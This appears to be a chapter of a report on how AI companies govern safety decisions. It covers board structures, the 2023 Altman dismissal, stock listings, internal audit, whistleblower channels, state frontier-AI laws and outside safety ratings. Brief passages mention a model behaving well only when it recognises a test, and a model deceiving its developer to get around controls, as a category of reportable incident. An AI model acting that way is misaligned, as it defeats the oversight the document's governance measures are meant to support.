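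### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's equivalent of Anthropic's trust is its original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Under the 2025 restructuring, only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. This power covers the whole board, while Anthropic's trust elects four of seven directors. The Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, belongs to the foundation. The company's directors therefore cannot abolish the committee, and an investor who bought half of OpenAI would not gain control of it.

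The foundation is less independent than this suggests. When the restructuring closed, Zico Kolter was the only one of its directors who did not also sit on the company's board. The others, including Sam Altman, were in effect appointing themselves. Directors who approved a launch as members of the company's board are unlikely to use the foundation's power to dismiss themselves for it. Paul Christiano's arrival in September 2026 helps, but the foundation would be more independent if most of its directors had no seat on the company's board.

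The foundation also has money at stake. When the restructuring closed, it held about 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at a $500 billion valuation. Because the foundation spends its wealth on charitable work, directors may see a model that earns billions as a way to fund cures for diseases. The rule that they may consider only the mission in safety decisions does not remove this temptation, because the charitable work is part of the mission. Anthropic avoided the problem by giving its trust a share that pays nothing.

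OpenAI's arrangement has stronger outside enforcement than Anthropic's. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise nonprofits in their states and obtained written commitments from OpenAI, while no public official has a similar agreement with Anthropic. But they may not use their powers, since they have small staffs for this work and many other duties. They could also agree to relax the terms. A critic quoted by Fortune said that if OpenAI's structure made a stock-market listing difficult, he would not be surprised to see the company ask them to modify the 2025 agreement.

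| | What it controls | Who can enforce it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | What directors must weigh | Shareholders with 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed | The board and a majority of the votes |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four of Anthropic's seven directors | Anthropic, and shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough | Apparently the founders and employees together |
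| OpenAI Foundation | All of OpenAI's directors | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | The foundation's own directors, if the attorneys general do not object |

A chatbot's users, and anyone else it might harm, cannot directly enforce any of the three arrangements. For a startup, I would still choose something like Anthropic's trust over the status alone, with the rules for overriding it published from the start. In a simple version, the 50-person tutoring company could let a children's charity with no shares appoint one director and require the charity's consent to remove her.

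### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the business, and investors, including Microsoft, elected none of its directors. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors used the board's greatest formal power by dismissing Altman as chief executive and removing him from the board, a decision no shareholder had the right to reverse.

The directors complained that Altman had not been candid with them but gave almost no details, even to the staff. They looked for a way to continue without him. That month Dario Amodei rejected a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any employees who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer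 unless the board reinstated him and resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him.

Altman was back within a week. Of the four directors who had voted to remove him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board. A law firm later reviewed the events and concluded that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He rejoined the board in March 2024.

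Many people concluded that formal power over an AI company does not give real control. The company's value is mostly in its staff, who can leave, and in its computing power, which OpenAI got from its largest investor. If a board dismisses a popular chief executive, most of the staff may leave too. Employees who owned part of OpenAI also stood to lose a lot of money if it collapsed. On this view, no trust or foundation can hold out against the founder, staff and investors together, however well lawyers draft its powers.

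The other reading is that the board's power worked but the directors used it badly. Altman lost his job, and nobody seriously argued that the vote was invalid. But the directors asked 770 people to accept the loss of their leader, and perhaps much of their wealth, because of one vague complaint. They had no permanent successor ready and had not prepared Microsoft. If they had published a dated list of what Altman had concealed from them, some of the 700 might not have signed. The directors' retreat was also only partial, since Altman came back without his board seat and had to accept a review of his conduct.

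I find the second reading more convincing about what went wrong that week, but the first is right about how much a board needs its staff. Better preparation might have cut the share of employees who signed from 91% to 60%, but OpenAI would still have struggled to survive losing that many. The directors could have asked for much less, such as a three-week delay to one model, and few engineers would have resigned over that. Kolter said the Safety and Security Committee met no pushback when it later asked for delays to two models. A committee is probably wise to treat dismissal as a last resort and to use its smaller powers often enough that people get used to them.

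Anthropic has since given a similar coalition a formal role. If thezvi is right, its founders and staff could overrule the trust by voting, whereas OpenAI's founder and staff had no vote on the directors and won by threatening to leave. Having a vote makes a dispute less likely to wreck the company, but it also means the trustees know in advance that they would probably lose if they acted without the staff's support.

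### What investors can ask for

Investors have the most influence in the weeks before they invest. They can ask for a written safety plan, notice of any material change to it, a named safety officer, and a promise to report serious incidents within a fixed time. An investor with a board seat can get most of this anyway, so these rights matter more to smaller investors and large customers.

Investors can strengthen a condition by holding back some of the money until the company meets it. Suppose the tutoring company raises $20 million, but receives $5 million of it only after it has hired two child-safety specialists and an outside tester has checked the voice mode. Lawyers already know how to write such terms, since most of the money Amazon promised OpenAI also depended on later conditions. A company short of cash might hire the first two people who apply, so the safety officer rather than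 the founder should confirm that the company has met the condition.

There is little public evidence that investors ask for any of this. The agreements are private, including the one that sets out investors' rights at Anthropic. Gruendel says Figure's safety roadmap helped persuade two investors, but nothing suggests that they made the company keep to it.

Microsoft came closest to real authority, through the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI, but it allegedly launched a model without waiting for that board's review. An investor that also sells the product has the same reason to release it quickly as the company does.

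Some large investors are in a poor position to demand information. Amazon and Google each hold Anthropic stakes worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But Google builds rival models and Amazon has also invested in OpenAI, so Anthropic would be foolish to send either a detailed account of its models' weaknesses. An outside tester could read the details instead and tell the investors only whether the company had met its conditions. Both investors hold non-voting shares, so their influence comes from contracts, mainly for the computing power they sell. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion with Google's cloud business and $110 billion with Amazon's.

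Shareholders sometimes press for safety, but a founder with enough votes can ignore them. Activist shareholders at Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls through shares with extra votes, raised children's safety at annual meetings for years, and the company resisted. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, another Reuters report, published in The Straits Times. Extra votes can protect a careful founder from investors who want to move faster, which is the usual worry, but they also protected Zuckerberg from some investors who wanted more care.

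### What a stock-market listing changes

When a company lists its shares, most of the private agreements about board seats and vetoes end. Control then depends on the votes attached to each class of shares, so founders who want to keep control have to arrange extra votes before the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic had never given its leaders extra votes before it prepared to list.

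SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026 at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion and raised $75 billion. Reuters said the listing concentrates power with Elon Musk, whereas Anthropic's spreads it among seven people. An xAI employee who thinks Grok needs another month of testing must persuade Musk, or directors who serve with his support. An Anthropic employee with the same concern about a product could turn to a trust that elects most of the board and, if that fails, to the seven founders, four of whom could outvote the other three. Buyers of SpaceX shares also bought a rocket business, so Grok's safety may get only a small part of their attention.

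A listing also forces a company to describe its risks in a document that investors can sue over. Anthropic's prospectus has about 94 pages of them, according to International Business Times, including a warning that a catastrophic incident could cause damage too large to insure. Companies list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the length is little evidence of how careful Anthropic is. The prospectus also warns that Anthropic's public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, as NDTV Profit noted. A company that has told investors it may delay products for safety will find it easier to do so later.

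Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's public benefit status might make some investors pay less for the stock. No such discount was obvious in November, when Anthropic priced its shares above its range and they opened at $111.50, a third higher than the listing price. Investors may have liked the governance, or expected so much growth that they didn't care about it. Their opinion of it will matter more when Anthropic delays an expensive project.

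On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. As thezvi reads it, the prospectus is more guarded, treating a general slowdown as something for the whole industry, not Anthropic alone. The two statements can both be true, because a company may hold back a model it thinks is dangerous and still refuse to slow down when its only reason to do so is that the field is moving too fast.

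The founders' votes protect them from shareholders who would want to remove them over a delay, but not from their company's obligations to suppliers. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of that is due within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion at an annual rate. It also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing brought in roughly $79 billion more, so it could afford to delay a model for months. It could not hold back its best products for several years without borrowing or selling more shares, and the buyers of those shares would have influence beyond their votes.

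A listing lets employees sell shares. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, while most holders must wait up to 180 days and the founders up to a year. Once staff have sold some shares, they have less to lose from a delay or from resigning in protest. In 2023, OpenAI's staff had most of their wealth tied to the company's survival. Employees of a listed company might be more willing to hear why the board wants to stop a launch, or even why it has dismissed their chief executive.

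## Audits, reporting channels and legal duties

Even directors who are hard to remove get most of their information from managers. An internal auditor and a reporting channel for employees give them other sources, and the law also requires some companies to report to the government and the public. These checks matter most when managers would rather not hear about a problem, so none of them should require a manager's permission.

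### Internal audit in practice

A chief risk officer reports to the board on the size of the company's risks, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report. Schuett argues that the developers of the most capable models need a head of internal audit, which none of them seemed to have when he wrote.

He gives several reasons to distrust a developer's own safety tests. Staff may not have tested for a particular ability, and laboratory results may not hold once the public uses the model. The people who run the tests often built the model and want to launch it. Most tests also record what a model does, not why, so a model that could recognise a test might behave well only during the test. An auditor could find out which tests other developers run, sit in on discussions of the results, and challenge interpretations that favour launching on schedule. The auditor could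 also interview staff and read documents to learn whether the company follows its safety framework.

Schuett concedes that this would slow the company down. He thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in OpenAI's risk assessments of GPT-4, which could have delayed that launch by weeks or months. He answers that a rushed launch can cost more than a delay, and cites the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. But auditors who check risk controls might well have missed a factual error in a demo, which weakens the example.

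Managers also find informal ways to influence auditors. An auditor who hopes to run a product team one day has a reason to go easy on its current head. Using outside auditors partly addresses this problem. Good candidates are also scarce because few people understand both auditing and AI. Schuett suggests teaching some auditors about AI and some AI specialists about auditing.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that an internal audit team could examine the model itself, the systems around it, such as security and monitoring, or the way people make decisions about it. Checks on a model give the most direct evidence of danger but go out of date fastest, because users keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Checks on decision-making are cheaper and stay valid for longer, but they can give false comfort. In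 2017, for example, the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, but attackers still got in through a known flaw that nobody had patched.

A young company doesn't have to hire a whole audit team. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, later split the work between its own staff and outsiders, and did most of it in-house by 2024. An outside firm can start quickly, but it needs access to the company's confidential information. Gomez and colleagues favour employing a head of audit who brings in specialists when needed.

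Companies usually audit their riskiest areas once a year, which is slow for a developer that releases a major model about every 110 days. A quick review of one urgent question takes six to eight weeks, as much as half the time between releases. More frequent audits would also take more time from the safety staff who answer auditors' questions. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest reserving frequent audits for the areas that change fastest and for the aftermath of incidents.

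Auditors need incident records and interviews to learn what happened at a company, because policies show only what managers intended. They sometimes also need technical material that the company is afraid to share. The company can require auditors to examine the most sensitive items on a closed computer system from which no data can be removed. When OpenAI let Apollo Research, a testing organisation, inspect the hidden reasoning of two models, it limited the time and rate of access. If a company refuses access altogether, the auditor's report should state how much less certain its conclusions are.

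### What an auditor would test in a release decision

Suppose the chatbot company retrained its warmer new version, tested it again and launched it. The testers found four harmful replies in 5,000 conversations, one fewer than the limit of 1 in 1,000 allows. The board asks the auditor to examine the decision.

She first checks the dates, because a limit written after seeing the results is of little use. She then rereads 500 of the 4,996 conversations that the testers marked as harmless and finds two harmful replies they missed, which brings the count to six, one over the limit. If the remaining conversations are like her sample, the true count is about 24. This estimate is rough, with a 95% range of about 6 to 76, so she asks for all the rest to be reread.

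Next she checks that customers got the model the testers saw. Engineers can compute a digital fingerprint of each version, and the two fingerprints should match. She also checks what the retraining changed. If engineers only taught the chatbot to refuse the exact prompts that had produced harmful replies, a user who rewords one of those prompts may still get a harmful reply.

The withdrawal rule needs its own test. She could insert 50 conversations with known harmful replies into the monitoring system and count how many it flags. She could also ask the engineer on duty to switch back to the old version at a quiet hour, to check that the switch works.

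Finally, she looks at the company's other launches. Gomez and colleagues suggest searching for products launched despite an unresolved written safety objection, and for launches that the safety rules stopped or changed. If she finds that the rules stopped or changed none of 20 launches, either every product was safe or the rules have no effect, and she should be able to tell which by examining the closest calls.

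The auditor should not approve launches, because she would then be auditing her own decisions and product heads would treat her as one more manager to persuade.

### A reporting channel for employees

Employees come across problems by accident, including some that auditors, who mostly find what they think to look for, would miss. Schuett suggests that internal audit should also receive reports from whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing in their own organisation. Internal auditors are more independent than a department under the chief executive, and because they work inside the company, an engineer can show them dangerous technical details without leaking anything.

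At the chatbot company, a report could go to the head of audit and an outside director at the same time, so that neither could suppress it alone. Both should see the employee's own words. They might have two working days to acknowledge a report and five to decide whether to delay a launch. A report that accuses one of them should go only to the other. Robert Gruendel's warnings about Figure's robots allegedly went only to the executives whose decisions he was criticising.

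Anonymity helps less in a small company. If a safety team has eight people and one of them raised the same concern at a meeting last week, everyone will guess who wrote the report, so the company also needs a rule against retaliation. Vague anonymous reports are also hard to investigate, so the reporting software should let the director ask questions without learning the author's name. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so the manager concerned should normally get to respond before the directors act.

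The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large developers to have a channel of this kind. Safety staff must be able to report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or is breaking the law's other rules. The company must update the person who made the report every month. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. A quarterly update could reach them after the product in question has launched, so a sensible company would share urgent reports sooner.

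SB 53 also bars developers of frontier models, whatever their revenue, from retaliating against safety staff for certain reports. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. An employee who sues must show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can grant temporary relief while the case is pending, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter her colleagues from speaking up.

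This protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. Devin Kim, who took up safety at xAI alongside other work, might not have qualified even if the law had taken effect in time. The danger must also be catastrophic, which excludes a robot that might fracture one person's skull. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

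SB 53 doesn't include journalists or outside testers among the people to whom staff can report, so it would do little for a researcher dismissed for talking too much to safety organisations, which is how Mikita Balesni describes his dismissal from OpenAI. Employees whom the new rules don't cover can still use an older California law that protects reports of legal violations, but it may not protect a warning about a product that is dangerous but legal.

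### Contracts that discourage reports

Reporting channels are of little use to employees whose contracts make them afraid to speak. A non-disclosure agreement can cover everything an employee learned at work, and a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism even if it reveals nothing confidential. The harshest contracts let the company cancel a former employee's shares, or exclude her from share sales, if she violates either term.

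This threat gets stronger as the share price rises, so share-forfeiture clauses are most effective at deterring people from speaking out at the fastest-growing companies. Suppose an engineer's shares were worth $100,000 when she signed, and the price has since risen fifteenfold. Speaking out could now cost her $1.5 million. Hardly anyone would risk that much, so the company doesn't need to carry out the threat.

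Companies have secrets worth protecting. Someone who published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could cause the disaster they were warning about. A confidentiality clause can protect such secrets by naming them, while leaving employees free to talk to directors, regulators and an agreed outside evaluator. The company should not require employees to stay silent to keep shares they have already earned. Investors can check both terms by reading the standard exit agreement before they invest.

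SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop safety staff from making the reports the law protects. The ban does not specifically address share forfeiture. It also refers to employees, so it is less clear how much it helps former employees who want to speak publicly.

### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of the heavier duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. This includes revenue from affiliated companies, so SpaceX's sales count toward xAI's total.

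Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, reviews test results and safeguards when deciding on a launch, and uses outside testers, as well as the internal governance that ensures these processes are carried out. The law does not require a safety officer, a board safety committee or a veto. The company can choose its own arrangement, but it faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it departs from its published framework. The law also prohibits the company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, except for statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

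Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency office within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most categories of incident require death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face caused no reported deaths or injuries, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if it fit the remaining category. That category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the attack fits. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The office might have learned of a problem like this from those summaries.

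New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have barred a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, MultiState reported. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). All three states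 now mainly require developers to disclose their practices, and let them decide whether to launch.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. It passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The auditor and the company may have no financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may require that they be read on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The company must publish the auditor's report, with suitable redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

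The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has designated and empowered senior people to carry out the rules. This is the closest any of the three laws comes to requiring a review of who owns safety. An auditor who took this requirement seriously would ask who can dismiss the safety officer, whether her staff has grown with the number of releases, and what happened the last time she objected to a launch.

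Illinois also requires an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly summaries for directors. California's SB 53 already requires much the same, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois requirement as going beyond California's. The Illinois law also forbids retaliation against employees who report violations of it in good faith, according to LegiScan. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, so employees there have to rely on other laws.

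### The EU code and the White House accord

The European Union's AI Act has no rule on internal audit, but its code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to one. Many frontier developers have signed the voluntary code, which explains how to meet the Act's requirements. Its safety chapter covers models that pose what the EU calls systemic risk. Under the chapter's eighth commitment, a company must define and document who is responsible for checking that its risk controls are adequate, and must report the results to its board or an equivalent body.

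Gomez and colleagues point out that the code lets the company choose an internal audit team, an outside firm or a mixture of the two to do this work. A company could therefore give the job to someone too junior to criticise the chief executive. Even so, the code requires a named person to report to the board, which is more than any of the American laws requires.

The White House accord of September 2026 is much weaker because it is voluntary and has no legal force. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, and President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. A signatory that dismissed its auditor would face no penalty under the accord.

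A safety officer at one of these companies could still cite her company's signature to support a request for an audit. The board could also copy the promises into the safety committee's charter. Managers would then have to keep them or persuade the directors to change the charter.

### Which duties begin at which size

The main duties under the three state laws depend on computing power and revenue.

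| Duty | Computing used in training | Revenue in the previous year | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Over 10²⁶ operations | Any | California, New York, Illinois |
| Report critical safety incidents | Over 10²⁶ operations | Any | California (15 days), New York and Illinois (72 hours) |
| Avoid retaliating against safety staff for protected reports | Over 10²⁶ operations | Any | California, Illinois |
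| Publish and follow a safety framework | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million | California, New York, and Illinois from 2028 |
| Run an anonymous channel that reaches directors | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million | California, Illinois |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million | Illinois from 2028 |

Three invented companies show how this works.

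| Company | Valuation | Computing it uses for training | Revenue | Duties in the table above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 40-person firm whose companion chatbot runs on another developer's model | $40 million | 10²¹ operations | $4 million | None |
| A maker of humanoid robots | $30 billion | 10²⁴ operations | $50 million | None |
| A large model developer | $200 billion | 10²⁷ operations | $5 billion | All |

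The small firm trains its supplier's model further, using only a hundred-thousandth of the threshold amount of computing. California's definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing that the company itself has used or intends to use, so the firm probably doesn't inherit the supplier's duties. The supplier must assess the underlying model for catastrophic risk, but these laws don't require anyone to check what the small firm did with it.

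Figure, the robot maker, also has none of these duties, although investors value it at $30 billion. Its valuation rose fifteenfold in 19 months, but a higher valuation does not by itself add duties under these laws.

The revenue test also lags behind growth, because it uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A frontier developer that earns $300 million in 2027 and $5 billion in 2028 does not count as large until January 2029. Illinois then gives it another 90 days before it must hire an auditor, so it could go through its fastest year of growth without one.

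Other laws still apply to the two smaller companies. Under product liability law, a person injured by a defective product can sue the maker or seller, whatever its size. This law clearly covers the robot maker. If a home robot breaks a customer's arm, the court can consider whether a safer design was practical and whether the company warned of the danger. If the safety officer had requested an emergency stop in a memo and been overruled, the memo would be powerful evidence against the company. Injured employees usually claim through workers' compensation insurance instead, and workplace safety inspectors can investigate.

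The chatbot firm's liability is less certain, because courts do not always treat software, or the words it produces, as a product. A family could also sue for negligence, but would have to show that the firm was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. A firm with $4 million in revenue may be unable to pay large damages. Liability will influence the firm more if an insurer or a large customer asks to see its safety tests before signing a contract.

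Rules on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, could fill part of this gap. In a note on SB 53, ZwillGen (2025) said that some states were considering separate bills on these chatbots and on AI in mental health treatment. Such rules depend on what the product does, so a 40-person firm could be covered from its first day. If a state required a plan for users who talk about suicide, for example, someone at the firm would have to write the plan, test it and take responsibility for it. The robot maker might face the same rule if it gave its home robot a friendly personality.

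### Are outside duties worth having?

The best argument for legal duties is that a company's leaders can undo nearly every other safety measure. OpenAI closed several safety teams, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Schuett supports internal audit but doesn't think regulators should rely on companies to adopt it voluntarily, since developers would then "grade their own homework". A law also applies to competitors, so a careful company loses less by obeying it than by making the same promise alone. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats.

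One argument against audits is that they burden young companies. Gomez and colleagues budget 280 days of work for three audits in their examples. At $3,000 a day, that would cost $840,000, or about 0.17% of revenue for a developer whose revenue has just passed $500 million. The 40-person chatbot firm would have to spend 21% of its revenue, and might have to dismiss its only safety specialist to pay for the audits.

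This is a good reason to exempt small firms from annual audits, as Illinois has done. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", though they acknowledged that such companies might pose catastrophic risks later. Large developers have a better complaint about differences between states. For example, California gives them 15 days to report an incident, while Illinois gives them 72 hours. But a company can follow the strictest rule everywhere, and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws already work as a national standard.

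The objection that these laws reward paperwork is harder to answer, because they give companies a reason to write vague frameworks. A large developer that promises four weeks of testing and does three has broken its framework and may owe a penalty. If it had promised only "appropriate testing", it could do three weeks, or even one, with much less risk. A company can also delete a strict promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

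The penalties are too small to change this. Illinois can charge up to $3 million for a repeated violation. OpenAI, whose sales were running at more than $40 billion a year in August 2026, would take in that much in less than 40 minutes. Bad publicity might cost it more, but only if the violation becomes public.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the state's outside audit requirement as a move from documents that companies write about themselves to independent verification. An audit should catch a company that ignores its own rules, but it will do less about a company with weak rules, because the auditor mainly checks compliance with a framework that the company wrote. Illinois could partly fix this by requiring every framework to include a few specific items, such as the name of the person who can stop a launch and the minimum number of days for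 testing.

For smaller companies, the cheapest duties would probably do the most good: naming a safety owner, giving employees a way to reach a director, and removing contract terms that punish employees for speaking up. The 40-person firm could meet all three with a few days of work and a modest legal bill. Legislators could reasonably require them of any company whose product might seriously hurt someone, however little computing power it uses.

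## How to judge a company's safety governance from outside

The law requires some large developers to publish safety documents, but most AI companies have no such obligation. An investor, a hospital choosing a supplier, an engineer with a job offer and a journalist have to judge a company from what it publishes and the questions it is willing to answer. They want to know whether someone there has the power to stop a dangerous launch and would use it.

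### Which evidence to trust

Evidence is strong if careful companies produce it much more often than careless ones. Suppose half of all AI companies are careful. If 95% of careful companies and 90% of careless ones publish a statement of values, reading one raises the chance that a company is careful from 50% to only 51% (95 ÷ 185). If 40% of careful companies and 5% of careless ones can document a launch they delayed for safety at significant cost, seeing that record raises the chance to 89%. The percentages are illustrative, but the order of this table follows the same reasoning.

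| Evidence, weakest first | What it adds | How a careless company could have it too |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of values | Very little | It copies a competitor's |
| Named safety officer | Someone to question, and to hold responsible | It gives her a title but no power or staff |
| Published rule | A promise that outsiders can catch the company breaking | It fills the rule with "may" and "as appropriate" |
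| Outside audit | A second person has seen the records | It lets the auditor check only the paperwork |
| Documented costly decision | Proof that the people in charge gave something up | It delays a product that wasn't ready anyway |

The order isn't rigid, since a rule that requires 20 days of testing and names the person who can stop a launch is better evidence than an audit of whether staff filled in their forms. To count as evidence, a decision that involved a sacrifice needs a date, a reason and some measure of what the company gave up. Anthropic's reassignment of 150 product engineers has all three, although the account comes from Anthropic itself.

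Missing evidence should usually count for less. With the same percentages, finding no record of a delay lowers the chance that a company is careful from 50% to 39%. The drop should be much smaller for startups, which rarely publish such records. If 10% of careful startups and 5% of careless ones do, finding none lowers the chance only to 49%. A refusal to answer a direct question under a confidentiality agreement is more worrying, because a careful company would have an answer and little reason to withhold it.

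### Documents and questions

The first step is to collect the documents:

- the safety framework, with every earlier version that web archives have kept
- the safety reports for the last three major launches, with the dates of the launches and the reports
- the certificate of incorporation, the safety committee's charter and any prospectus
- the whistleblowing policy and the standard exit agreement
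- court filings, agreements with regulators, and job advertisements for safety posts

Next, the reader writes one line for each of the five decision rights, naming who holds it and which document supports that. Some lines will stay blank. She asks the company about those, preferably as they applied to the last launch, since people find it easier to be vague about policy than about a specific event.

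| Question | Answer that proves little | Answer that counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the safety limit for your last launch, and when? | "Our standards are rigorous" | A written limit with a date before the first test result |
| Who decided to release it? | "It was a team effort" | One name or title, and a note of who disagreed |
| When did someone last stop or delay a launch? | "Our safety officer can stop any launch" | An example with a date, a length and a cost |
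| How soon did the board hear of your last serious incident? | "We keep the board fully informed" | The date of the incident and the date of the notice |
| Who checked the tests? | "Independent experts" | The tester's report, who paid for it, and whether the tester could publish without permission |

Finally, she checks the answers with someone the company's managers don't supervise, such as an outside tester or a former member of the safety team. She should repeat the exercise after the next large funding round.

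An investor can ask for board minutes before investing. A customer can write the company's answers about safety into the contract, with a right to terminate if they turn out to be false. A recruit can read the exit agreement before accepting the job. A journalist has the least access, but can compare old and new versions of the company's safety framework and publish the differences.

### A study of 12 safety frameworks

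Two organisations have already done part of this work for the largest developers. One is SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. Its *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026 version) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0% on a criterion its framework didn't mention and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Phrases like "we may consider" earned less than firm promises.

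The criteria fall into four parts, each worth a quarter of the total score: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Within governance, decision-making counts for 25%, advice and challenge for 20%, audit for 20%, oversight for 20%, culture for 10% and transparency for 5%. Half of the oversight score, or only 2.5% of the total, is for a board committee that oversees risk. The other half is for a governing body outside the board, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

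The main finding is that the frameworks are too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has kept its promises. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest at 34%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%.

The gap was widest in governance, where a company that copied the best commitments would score 75%, but the median score was 20%. Eight of the 12 companies scored zero for an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow these arrangements from banks and airlines but have not done so. Good methods for measuring some AI risks may not exist yet.

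The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which the study describes as aspirational. Some scores are also out of date. The study assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which still contained the pledge to pause. SaferAI helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, and G42 came third. The study discloses this and gives its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether G42 deserved its place.

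### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI, covers nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

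A panel of seven outside experts then gave the grades. Five are AI researchers: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng. The others are Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the campaign group Encode. Reviewers graded only the areas that suited their expertise and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

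The table puts the two sets of results together. On the index's scale, an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

| Company | Framework score | Framework score for governance | Index grade | Index grade for governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ (2.66) | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C (2.28) | C |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ (1.32) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C (2.01) | C- |
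| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | Not rated | Not rated |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F (0.65) | F |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | Not rated | Not rated |
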